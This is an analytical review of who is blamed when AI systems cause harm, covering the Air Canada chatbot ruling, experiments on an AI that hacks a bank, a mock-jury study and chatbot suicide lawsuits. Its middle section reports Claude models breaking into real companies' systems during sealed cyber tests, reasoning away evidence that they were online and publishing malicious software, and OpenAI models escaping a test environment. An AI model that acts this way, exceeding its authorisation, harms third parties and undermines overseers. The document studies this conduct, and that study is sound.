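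In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and ordered the airline to pay. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission".

The airline's argument would have created a responsibility gap. A chatbot has no money and nobody can sue it, so if it alone were responsible, Moffatt would have had a valid complaint and nobody to bring it against. He also had no reason to think he was dealing with anyone but the airline. As PYMNTS points out, a customer who reads an invented policy in the company's own support channel cannot tell it from a real one.

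Moffatt's case involved a different kind of wrong from AeonTech's, and that difference probably matters more than the technology. Participants found AeonTech less liable because the legal question was about prejudice, and they doubted that software had any. Moffatt's claim did not depend on whether the chatbot meant to mislead him. He lost money because he relied on what the airline told him, and a clerk's honest mistake would have cost him just as much. So an algorithm seems most useful as an excuse when the wrong consists of a bad motive, and least useful when the organisation owed someone a correct answer or a safe machine. This is an inference from a handful of experiments and one small-claims case, and no study has directly compared the two kinds of wrong.

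California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused a harm autonomously. Neither that rule nor the Air Canada decision stops a deployer from blaming a human. In the bakery case, the storage company could not successfully argue that its agent had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that the bookkeeper should never have typed "clear out the old stuff".

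## An AI agent that steals from bank accounts

In five experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States, Carro and Lagnado studied whom people blame when an AI system carries out a vague instruction in a harmful way. In their basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

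Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how well it could foresee the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without it. In the first experiment, they judged the AI more harshly than Brown on all four measures. They rated the AI 80 for causing the losses and 68 for foresight, compared with 42 and 38 for Brown.

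### Who chose the crime

In the second experiment, Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's agency, by which they mean how much it decides for itself. (Researchers on mind perception use the same word for the ability to think and plan.)

In the low-agency version, Brown tells the AI to get the money by infiltrating accounts at Zonda, so he chooses both the goal and the means. In the medium-agency version, he asks only for money, and the AI decides to rob the bank. In the high-agency version, he mentions, without asking for anything, that he has promising political projects and wants to fund a campaign. The AI concludes that money would give it more influence and robs the bank for its own purposes.

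| AI agency | Who set the goal | Who picked the means | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | User | User | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | User | AI | 74 | 50 |
| High | AI | AI | 73 | 49 |

Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people for this experiment, but their three groups add up to 162, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Three extra participants couldn't account for differences as large as those between low and medium agency.

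Both ratings changed by less than one point between medium and high agency, although Carro and Lagnado had expected blame to keep shifting as the AI decided more. They suggest that people blame whoever acted knowingly, on purpose and without outside constraint. The AI already fits that description at medium agency because it chose the theft, and having its own goal at high agency doesn't make the theft any more its choice.

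That seems right, but other things could also have hidden a difference. With just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one. Lima and colleagues also found that some people don't think blaming a machine makes sense, and such people would give the AI a low rating however much it decided for itself. Ratings of the AI did vary a lot between participants, with standard deviations of about 30 points.

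Brown's blame rating of 49 at high agency is the oddest in the table. Participants blamed him as much as a man who asked for money, though he had asked for nothing. They may have disliked his political ambitions, or they may have blamed him because he was the only human in the story. The second explanation would fit Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people look for a responsible human after a serious harm.

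### The same orders given to a human

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table combines the results with those for the matching stories from the second experiment.

| Who gave the instruction | What it was | Who did the hacking | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Hack the bank | AI | 87 | 47 |
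| AI | Hack the bank | Human | 57 | 87 |
| Human | Make money | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | Make money | Human | 26 | 94 |

Participants blamed the AI 27 points less when someone had told it to hack the bank than when it had chosen to. Acting on orders reduced the human's blame by only 7 points. When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had.

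The human instructor also got more blame than the AI instructor for the same words, perhaps partly because the story is odd. Brown's orders come from an AI that plans to launch its own political campaign with the money, and participants may not have believed that anyone would rob a bank because an AI told him to make money. Carro and Lagnado similarly note that people can think of such a crime on their own.

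These comparisons are between groups that Carro and Lagnado recruited separately, and the people in the third experiment were about seven years older on average. The reported numbers are inconsistent in this experiment too, because some of the statistical tests imply 168 participants and the paper gives 160. The 40-point gap between the obedient human and the obedient AI is too large for these problems to explain, but they might explain a difference of five or ten points.

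### More parties to blame

In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer, the company that built the AI. In the low-agency story, the developer learns from its own security tests that the AI can suggest ways to attack banks, and releases it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-agency story, the developer skimps on tests that could have revealed the problem, and Brown goes grocery shopping while the AI works, although the developer expects users to supervise it.

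The fifth experiment again left out the developer and described the AI as two parts. A language model interprets Brown's request and plans the steps, and an acting tool with access to the necessary resources carries them out.

| Story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency, basic story | 87 | 47 | – |
| Low agency, developer added | 88 | 49 | 78 |
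| Low agency, AI in two parts | 93 | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | – |
| Medium agency, basic story | 50 | 74 | – |
| Medium agency, developer added | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Medium agency, AI in two parts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | – |

The results text for the fourth experiment repeats the text for the fifth, including a comparison between a model and a tool that wasn't part of the fourth. The fourth experiment's figures therefore have to come from the paper's table and appendix.

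When the AI had medium agency, the careless developer got the most blame of the three parties, significantly more than the AI that did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado present such ratings as evidence against a responsibility gap, but a developer that skimps on safety tests is at fault in the ordinary way, so the story contained no gap.

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding the developer lowers the user's ratings but does not change the AI's. For blame, this holds only at medium agency, where Brown's rating fell from 50 to 36 (p = 0.044) and the AI's fell from 74 to 68, which was not significant. But their own test found no reliable difference between the two drops, so the developer may have lowered both ratings a little. The drop in Brown's blame is still striking, because in this version he had also left the AI unsupervised.

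Splitting the AI in two had a clearer effect. At medium agency, Brown's blame fell from 50 to 28, and this time the test showed that his rating changed more than the AI's. Carro and Lagnado report that the split also lowered the AI's rating as a cause of the losses, from about 80 to 69. However, 69 is the language model's rating alone. They say they used the average of the two parts, which is about 74.

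Participants didn't have to divide a fixed amount of blame, so adding another party didn't force Brown's rating down. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts of the AI, which leaves less for the human, but each part got about as much blame as the whole AI had, and only Brown's rating fell. Participants may instead have found his vague request more innocent once the story described in detail what everyone else had done. The driver in Longin and colleagues' experiment was also blamed less when an AI assistant was on, while officers, managers and companies in other experiments were mostly blamed just as much. Having someone or something else to blame seems to reduce blame mainly for users, at least when they asked for nothing wrong.

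### Autonomy, intention and their rivals

Carro and Lagnado favour an explanation that combines autonomy and intention. In their view, people blame whoever intended the harmful act and was free not to do it, and see an AI under orders as less free than a human under orders. The five experiments count against some simpler explanations.

Closeness to the harm can't explain much of how people assigned blame. In earlier experiments with two humans, people generally saw the one nearer to the outcome as the bigger cause. But in the second experiment, the AI did the hacking in all three stories, and at low agency it got 40 points less blame than Brown. Closeness may have a small effect between parties of the same kind, since the acting tool got slightly more blame than the language model at medium agency (p = 0.039), though the two got similar blame at low agency.

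Norm violation explains the ratings better than intention does. At medium and high agency, the AI broke the law and Brown didn't. Giving the AI its own goal added no new crime, which would explain why high agency didn't change the ratings. Norm violation, unlike intention, also explains the blame for the developer, who never wanted anyone to rob a bank but ignored accepted standards for testing. But it doesn't explain why Brown got nearly twice as much blame as the AI at low agency, when both broke the law.

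Ratings of foresight mostly rose and fell with ratings of blame, but the developer was again an exception. Participants rated its foresight at 81 when its tests had revealed the danger and 62 when it had skimped on testing, yet they blamed it about equally in both cases. They may have thought that a developer that skimped on testing ought to have known about the danger, which is the obligation step in the Path Model of Blame. It is also hard to tell whether foresight caused blame, because the same people rated both, and Alicke's model predicts that people who already blame a party will exaggerate what it could foresee.

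Autonomy might still explain why an AI that obeys a criminal order gets so much less blame than a human who does. Participants may have assumed that the AI, unlike a person, couldn't refuse. This is plausible, and the gap is far bigger than the third of a point that the label "autonomous robot" added in Dawtry and Callan's accident reports. But Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that they didn't measure how much control participants thought each party had. They also called Brown "a malicious user" only in the low-agency story, so agency wasn't the only difference between that story and the medium-agency one. A cleaner test would keep the criminal order the same and tell half the participants that the AI often refuses such orders.

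In the bakery case, the bookkeeper would probably get more blame than Brown did at medium agency. The bookkeeper asked the agent to delete files and it deleted files, whereas robbing a bank was very different from what Brown asked for.

### Claude models that entered real systems

Carro and Lagnado mention that people might judge such stories differently if the human were testing the AI's security, or if the AI might know it was in a test. Something like this happened in a series of incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

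Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes exercises in which its Claude models had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, which belonged to an outside firm called Irregular, had live internet access because of a configuration mistake, and the models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

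These incidents fall somewhere between Carro and Lagnado's low and medium agency. Humans set the goal and told the models to attack, but the models picked the real targets. There was no user like Brown, because Anthropic both built and ran the models.

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the setup. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment means making the model behave as its makers intend. Anthropic thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe that real systems were part of the exercise. It listed checks that it and Irregular could have made, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". But it faulted one model, Claude Mythos 5, for how far it went to publish malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen real systems installed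 the software from there.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about the models. It now found that they had reasoned with bias, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish a task. It conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had relied on the models' own written reasoning.

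The main evidence came from rerunning the models from points within the incidents and changing what they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when its surroundings looked more obviously real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

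The July account resembles an excuse in the Path Model, in which people blame someone less for a harm they couldn't foresee because they had false information. Recklessness removes much of that excuse. Whether a program can literally be reckless is debatable, but fault in the model doesn't excuse the company that trained it. Anthropic says its instructions didn't state which systems the models were allowed to attack, and its checks before release hadn't warned of misalignment this severe. It added blame for the machine without reducing the blame on the humans, as participants did in most experiments with separate ratings. It still maintains that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

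According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Its internet access in that test was deliberate, so this incident is harder to blame on an accidental connection.

Most of the public evidence about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in how people interpreted it. The September account is more believable because it is less flattering to Anthropic's product. The company has also signed an agreement to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

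Early commentators mostly blamed humans. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) pointed out that people have to make sure a sealed environment is sealed, and that people make mistakes. In *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026), security experts wanted organisations to tighten their controls. Both articles appeared the day after the July account, so their judgments relied on the company's first version of events. *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* (Open Magazine, 2026) also faulted the agent, saying it can "mistake ability for permission". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the internet access to a configuration mistake that his firm fixed the same day (*Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, EconoTimes, 2026).

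Regulators have looked only at the companies. In October, the European Union's AI Office requested information from Anthropic and from OpenAI, whose models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, all of which a company can neglect.

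Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. However, the EU's AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Officials could still treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act does not cover the break-ins, the companies could be to blame for them without being liable under it.

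## Mock jurors told that the AI cannot be at fault

The participants in the bank-hacking experiments could blame the AI because the researchers put it on the list. American jurors can't, because an AI system isn't a legal person and no verdict form has a line for it. If some jurors privately think the software was at fault, they still have to assign its share of the fault to someone else, and court records can't show to whom. Nguyen and colleagues designed their mock-jury experiment to find out. They use the term "blame leakage" for blame that is first given to an AI system and then moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

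### Two of the four harms

The 199 participants first learned that an act would count as "legally relevant fault" only if a reasonably careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. A surgeon who operates with unwashed hands and infects a patient meets all three tests. Each participant then judged two of four stories, in which a victim loses $100,000 and sues both Z Inc., the company that built and deployed an AI called GenAIZ, and the AI's user.

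The data loss story resembles the bakery case. Mr V, who runs an online electronics shop, persuades his neighbour Mr U, a restaurant owner, to share a web server with him. V manages the server, stores both businesses' files without labels, and ignores two emails recommending free backups. U gives the password to GenAIZ and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that V's data is also on the server. GenAIZ finds the disk full and assumes that order data older than a week is useless, because complaints about food deliveries have to be settled within two days. It deletes that data without asking, and most of it belongs to V.

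In the leaked manuscript story, an author emails his unpublished novel to a few friends as an ordinary PDF, although his publisher had suggested sharing it through links that don't allow downloads. One friend, an editor, uploads the file to GenAIZ and asks it to write the feedback for him. Z Inc. trains its system on users' uploads unless they opt out, and GenAIZ later gives long excerpts to strangers, who post them online. The publisher cancels the book deal.

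The remaining stories involve a faked kidnapping and a harmful weight-loss plan, and in both the facts show that Z Inc. did not cause the loss.

In phase 1, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. In phase 2, they learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided 100% among the other three. In phase 3, they learned how the law turns percentages into money and divided the fault again. They saw a reminder of their earlier answers each time.

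### Who blamed the AI

In phase 1, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two stories. They gave it some fault in 97 of 389 verdicts (one person's answer about one story), or about a quarter. The share was 40% for the manuscript and 37% for the lost data, but only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan, where GenAIZ had done little or nothing wrong.

Some of these participants treated the AI as acting on its own. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed this. The first answer shifts blame in the way that Danaher and Lima's team feared. Such answers are easier to give on a form that requires the shares of fault to add up to 100.

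The fault participants assigned to the AI had little to do with how much of a mind they saw in AI systems. At the end of the study, they rated AI systems' agency (the ability to plan and control themselves) and experience (the ability to feel pain and pleasure). Fault assigned to the AI correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero, and the data rule out a correlation above about 0.3.

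Joo did find a link, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Joo asked how much of a mind people saw in the AI that had caused the harm, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about the chatbots participants use in daily life. Those answers may be a poor measure of what participants thought of GenAIZ. Two thirds of participants also rated both questions about feelings at zero, and so little variation makes a correlation hard to detect.

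### Ranking the victim, the company and the user

Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each person or company had caused the harm, meant it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. These are the steps of the Path Model of Blame, and Nguyen and colleagues turned them into ranks. A party that didn't cause the harm has rank 0. One that caused it unintentionally has rank 1 if it neither should nor could have prevented it, rank 2 if only one of these is true, and rank 3 if both are. One that caused it on purpose has rank 4. In the data loss story, V could and should have managed the server properly, so he has rank 3. U and Z Inc. could each have prevented the deletion but had no specific duty to, so both have rank 2.

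The ranks predicted the order of blame well. In phase 2, when two parties had both caused the harm by accident, the higher-ranked one got at least as much fault as the lower-ranked one 84% of the time. Shuffling each participant's percentages at random would have given 58%.

Participants should also have assigned similar fault to parties about whom they gave identical answers, but mostly they didn't. The two shares were within 10 points of each other in 37% of pairs, against 27% by chance. So participants who agreed that U and Z Inc. could both have prevented the loss, and that neither had a duty to, still often blamed one much more than the other. The yes-or-no format may explain some of this, since participants couldn't indicate that adding a confirmation step to GenAIZ was easier, or more obviously necessary, than writing a fuller request. This limitation matters to a court because the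 size of each share determines how much each party pays.

### Two measures of leakage

Write V, D and U for the percentages of the victim, deployer and user, with a 1 or 2 for the phase, and *a* for the AI's share in phase 1. Absolute leakage starts from the idea that the deployer should take over all of the AI's share. Any rise in the other two shares is then leakage:

absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = *a* − (D₂ − D₁)

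But a participant who has to cross one name off a list might simply scale up the remaining numbers until they add up to 100 again. Proportional leakage allows for this. It compares each phase 2 share with the scaled-up phase 1 share, which for the victim is V′ = 100 × V₁ ÷ (100 − *a*), and likewise for the others:

proportional leakage = (V₂ − V′) + (U₂ − U′) = D′ − D₂

Three participants initially divided fault in the manuscript story the same way, giving 10 to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Redistributing the AI's share in proportion to the others would give the victim roughly 11.8, the deployer 47.1 and the user 41.2. Their actual allocations in phase 2 were very different.

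| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | about 0 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 gave the AI's whole share to the company. P099 divided it proportionally, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". P033 added 15 points to the author's share and 10 to the editor's, but lowered the company's by 10, even though the company had built the AI.

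Nguyen and colleagues counted a rise as leakage only if it exceeded one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

| Who gained blame | Absolute measure (97 verdicts) | Proportional measure (95 verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total with leakage | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

(The proportional measure leaves out two verdicts that gave the AI all of the fault, because there is nothing to scale up.)

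The choice between 73% and 27% depends on what the AI most resembles in law. If it is like an employee, the absolute measure is right. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64%. If the AI is more like an insolvent defendant, the proportional measure fits better. In a 1983 California case, two solvent parties had 10% and 40% of the fault, and the court raised their shares to 20% and 80% to cover an insolvent party's half.

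The 27% is better evidence of how people think. Someone like P099 hasn't decided that the author was more careless. The effect is also smaller than it sounds, since 26 verdicts are about 7% of the 389. Nor is the 27% a net figure, because some participants moved blame towards the company. P167 did so, as did a participant who wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

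The experiment also had no comparison group for this step. The researchers removed the AI from every participant's form between phases 1 and 2, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed if they had asked the same question twice. Some participants probably just reconsidered the story, which could move blame in any direction, and some of that movement would count as leakage.

### What the percentages cost

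Two kinds of rule convert a jury's percentages into payments. One deals with the victim's own share:

- Under comparative negligence, victims lose only their own percentage. A victim who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000.
- Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing.
- Under a 50% bar, a victim with 49% of the fault can recover $51,000 and a victim with 50% recovers nothing.

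Most American states now use some version of the bar. *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer last updated in June 2026, lists ten states that bar victims from recovering damages at 50% fault and 25 that do so at 51%. Ten use comparative negligence without a cutoff, though New York has just added a cutoff for many car injuries. Four states and the District of Columbia keep contributory negligence, and South Dakota has its own rule.

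The other kind of rule decides how much the victim can collect from each defendant when there are several. Under proportionate liability, each pays only for its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is at fault, and that defendant has to recover the rest from the others. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share reaches a threshold such as 51%.

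If both defendants can pay, the victim ends up with the same amount under either rule. Suppose damages are $100,000 and the victim has 10% of the fault, the company 20% and the user 70%. The company bears $20,000, the user $70,000 and the victim $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the company might have to pay $90,000 at first and then pursue the user for $70,000. The rules give different results when the user cannot pay. The table shows what the company pays in that case, which is also all that the victim gets.

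| Rules | Victim 10%, company 20%, user 70% | Victim 10%, company 60%, user 30% | Victim 60%, company 10%, user 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, proportionate liability | $20,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% | $20,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| 50% bar, proportionate liability | $20,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
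| Contributory negligence, proportionate liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Several of these rules have a threshold at which one more percentage point of fault changes the payment by tens of thousands of dollars. That gives a sympathetic juror a reason to misstate the percentages. Legal scholars use the term "jury nullification" when jurors bend their findings to avoid a result they think is unfair.

### Jurors near a cliff

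To test for this in phase 3, Nguyen and colleagues taught about a third of the participants only the rules in the first row of the table. The others learned one rule with a cliff. An on-screen calculator showed everyone what their percentages would mean in dollars.

Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a cliff after the participant learned about it, nine of them in the victim's favour. Among people who learned no cliff rule, 3 of 131 crossed the same lines. None of the four cliff rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ran from 0.6 percentage points for joint and several liability to 6.8 for the version with a 51% threshold. When the researchers pooled all four, learning a cliff rule made a verdict 3.9 points more likely to end on the side that favoured the victim (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

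None of the participants who crossed the threshold mentioned the money. One raised the company's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, assuming that it had led the editor to believe his uploads were safe, though nothing in the story indicates this. Another cut the author's fault from 20% to zero after deciding that he couldn't have foreseen what his friend would do. A third lowered Mr V's share from 50% to 49%, called it "a small adjustment" and repeated the explanation from phase 2. Two others, who had explained their answers at length in the earlier phases, left the explanation box blank in this one.

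Nguyen and colleagues describe this as explaining away, which fits Alicke's model of blame. But the researchers also paid a dollar for each explanation among the most persuasive 30%, which gave participants a reason to write good arguments. An explanation like "I wanted him to get his money" was unlikely to earn the dollar. And with so few cases, some of these people may have honestly changed their minds, as the three in the comparison group presumably did.

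Real juries seem to respond much more strongly to cutoffs in compensation rules. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) analysed 823 findings from American civil trials in 2001 and 2005. Juries put more than half of the fault on the plaintiff in 21.9% of cases in states without a cutoff and in 7.6% of cases in states where a plaintiff more than 50% at fault gets nothing. After adjusting for case type and other differences, the gap was 21.5 percentage points.

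Some of that gap must come from lawsuits that nobody brought, since a plaintiff who expects to be found mostly at fault has little reason to sue in a state with a cutoff. But if that were the whole explanation, every other range's share of cases would have grown by about 18%, and findings of 40% to 49% would have risen from 12.1% of cases to about 14%. They rose to 19.5%. Many juries apparently set the plaintiff's share of fault just low enough for the plaintiff to be paid.

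Best and Donohue also describe an older experiment in which mock jurors who knew about the cutoff lowered the plaintiff's share only slightly. Mock juries may understate the effect in general. Participants in Nguyen's experiment didn't meet an injured person or hear a lawyer argue, and they could see their phase 2 numbers, which probably made them reluctant to change them. The finding that jurors rarely bend the facts is therefore the study's result least likely to hold in real trials.

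### Making careless deployers and users pay for each other

Nguyen and colleagues propose that, as an exception to the ordinary rules, joint and several liability should apply when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause a single harm. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability but make an exception for some kinds of pollution, and the EU's new product liability rules let victims claim the whole loss from any one of several liable companies.

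The proposal helps most when blame has shifted to a user who can't pay. Suppose P033's verdict decided the manuscript case and the editor had no money. The author would get $30,000 from Z Inc. under proportionate liability and $75,000 under joint and several liability.

He would still be $15,000 worse off than under P167's verdict, because P033 moved 15 points of blame onto the author himself, and no rule about how defendants split the damages can restore that money. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 verdicts. In another 17, blame shifted to both the victim and the user, so the exception would restore only part of the loss. By the absolute measure, victims would still lose something in 40 of the 97 verdicts.

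The loss can be much larger than 15 points in a state with a bar. Suppose a juror gives the victim 45%, the company 30%, the user 15% and the AI 10%. If the juror drops the AI and scales up the other shares proportionally, the victim's share becomes exactly 50%, and in ten states the victim gets nothing. If the company had absorbed the AI's share, the victim could have recovered $55,000. Instructing jurors to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's, as courts do with employees, would address this problem directly, whereas joint and several liability would not.

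The proposal has a firmer basis where it concerns false findings against companies. Jurors who want the victim paid may invent a little fault for a wealthy but innocent company. Among participants who learned about joint and several liability, 58 verdicts started with the company at zero fault, and in two of those the participants then gave it some fault. This is the only threshold that the experiment tested thoroughly, and the low rate is mildly reassuring, subject to the usual doubts about mock jurors.

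Whether the exception would make anyone more careful is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues expect it to push companies to invest in safer systems and insurance, but the experiment didn't test that, and evidence from other accidents doesn't clearly support it. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) studied accidental deaths in the United States between 1981 and 2004, excluding car crashes and illegal drug overdoses. Death rates fell after states cut back joint and several liability, and fell further the longer the change had been in place. The paper also cites an earlier study that found no significant effect.

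Their theory supports the proposal more than their data does. It predicts that the parties will take too little care under the cut-back rule when either one alone could have prevented the harm. The data loss story is such a case, since a confirmation step from Z Inc. or one more sentence from Mr U would probably have saved the files.

Joint and several liability can also be hard on minor contributors. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour it where one party is in a good position to monitor and control the others, as a main contractor is with subcontractors. A company that deploys an AI has some of that control, because it can make the system ask before it deletes. But the proposal also covers users, who have no control over the company. If Z Inc. were a start-up that was 60% at fault and went bankrupt, a restaurant owner who was 30%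 at fault could owe $90,000 for one hasty request. Nguyen and colleagues mention the cost to small developers and deployers, and argue that better incentives will justify slower deployment. They don't discuss the cost to users, which seems at least as serious. Limiting the exception to companies would avoid it.

Small deployers have another problem, since the study relies on contracts to settle the developer's share. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, takes the opposite view, stating that developers of the most powerful models routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test those models. The bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for a defective model and void any clause that makes the others cover the developer's share.

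Other proposals would rely less on a jury's percentages. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault, though only one of the four stories, the weight-loss plan, involves a physical injury. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts use the log of the user's exchange with the AI to find where the system departed from what the user had authorised. In the data loss case, courts would focus on the moment GenAIZ classed week-old orders as useless.

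These findings rest on only 199 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, which most American adults don't have. Another 94 people quit before finishing, many of them probably during the screening questions on arithmetic and reading. Participants decided alone, while real jurors deliberate together. The leakage results come from the 74 participants who blamed the AI, and three quarters of their verdicts concern two of the stories. Real jurors also never see a verdict form that lists the AI, so they never have to reassign blame they had given to it. A more direct test would tell jurors that either GenAIZ or a human technician from Z Inc. deleted the same files, and compare how much fault they assign to the shop owner.

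## Lawsuits over chatbots and deaths

In the stories that Nguyen and colleagues gave to mock jurors, the victim and the user were always different people. In many lawsuits over chatbots, they are the same person, often a teenager who died by suicide. In others, the user killed someone else. In both kinds of case, the user acted on purpose, so the company can argue that the user is at fault.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

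Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations. She was deciding whether the case could go ahead, and at that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so they were still untested.

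Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. He spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and thought social media was the problem. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the Daenerys Targaryen character that he could come home to her right away. The character asked him to, and he died that day.

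Garcia objected to the app's design as well as to what its characters said. The characters used sounds such as "Uhm", appeared to be typing, and often insisted they were real people. The app didn't confirm users' ages and was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

The defendants argued that free speech protected the app, that it was a service, not a product, and that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. They also pointed to the parents' conduct, arguing that Garcia hadn't alleged that she monitored Sewell's use of technology or read software warnings. Judge Conway replied that she knew of no legal authority requiring a plaintiff to show a history of heeding warnings.

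Florida law usually requires people to prevent someone's suicide only if they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. But it also recognises a duty when a defendant's activity creates a general, foreseeable risk to others that the defendant can control. Judge Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough against the company to meet this test. She also let the claims against Google go ahead, partly because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google employees had warned about its dangers. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

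The case never reached a jury because the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states, as a court filing disclosed in January 2026. In October, Character.AI entered bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Nguyen and colleagues worried about users who can't pay, but a developer can run out of money too. Other families with claims against the company may recover little unless they can also hold Google liable.

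### Speech, products and Section 230

Before a jury can decide who was at fault, a court has to decide whether the law allows the claim. Character Technologies' main argument was that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the characters' words, just as it protects video games. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but thought it had listed similar media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech."

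Judge Conway relied on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett distinguished between an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message and an AI that decides for itself what to exclude. In the second case, perhaps no human has expressed anything. Conway thought the characters resembled the second case and was "not prepared" to call their output speech at that stage. Courthouse News reported that she had said large language models "are not speech", but she had only declined to rule that their output was speech.

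The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory, and it is incomplete. Someone who asks a chatbot about politics plausibly has an interest in receiving the answer even if no human chose the words. But protecting the chatbot's words wouldn't necessarily protect every decision about the app, such as not checking users' ages.

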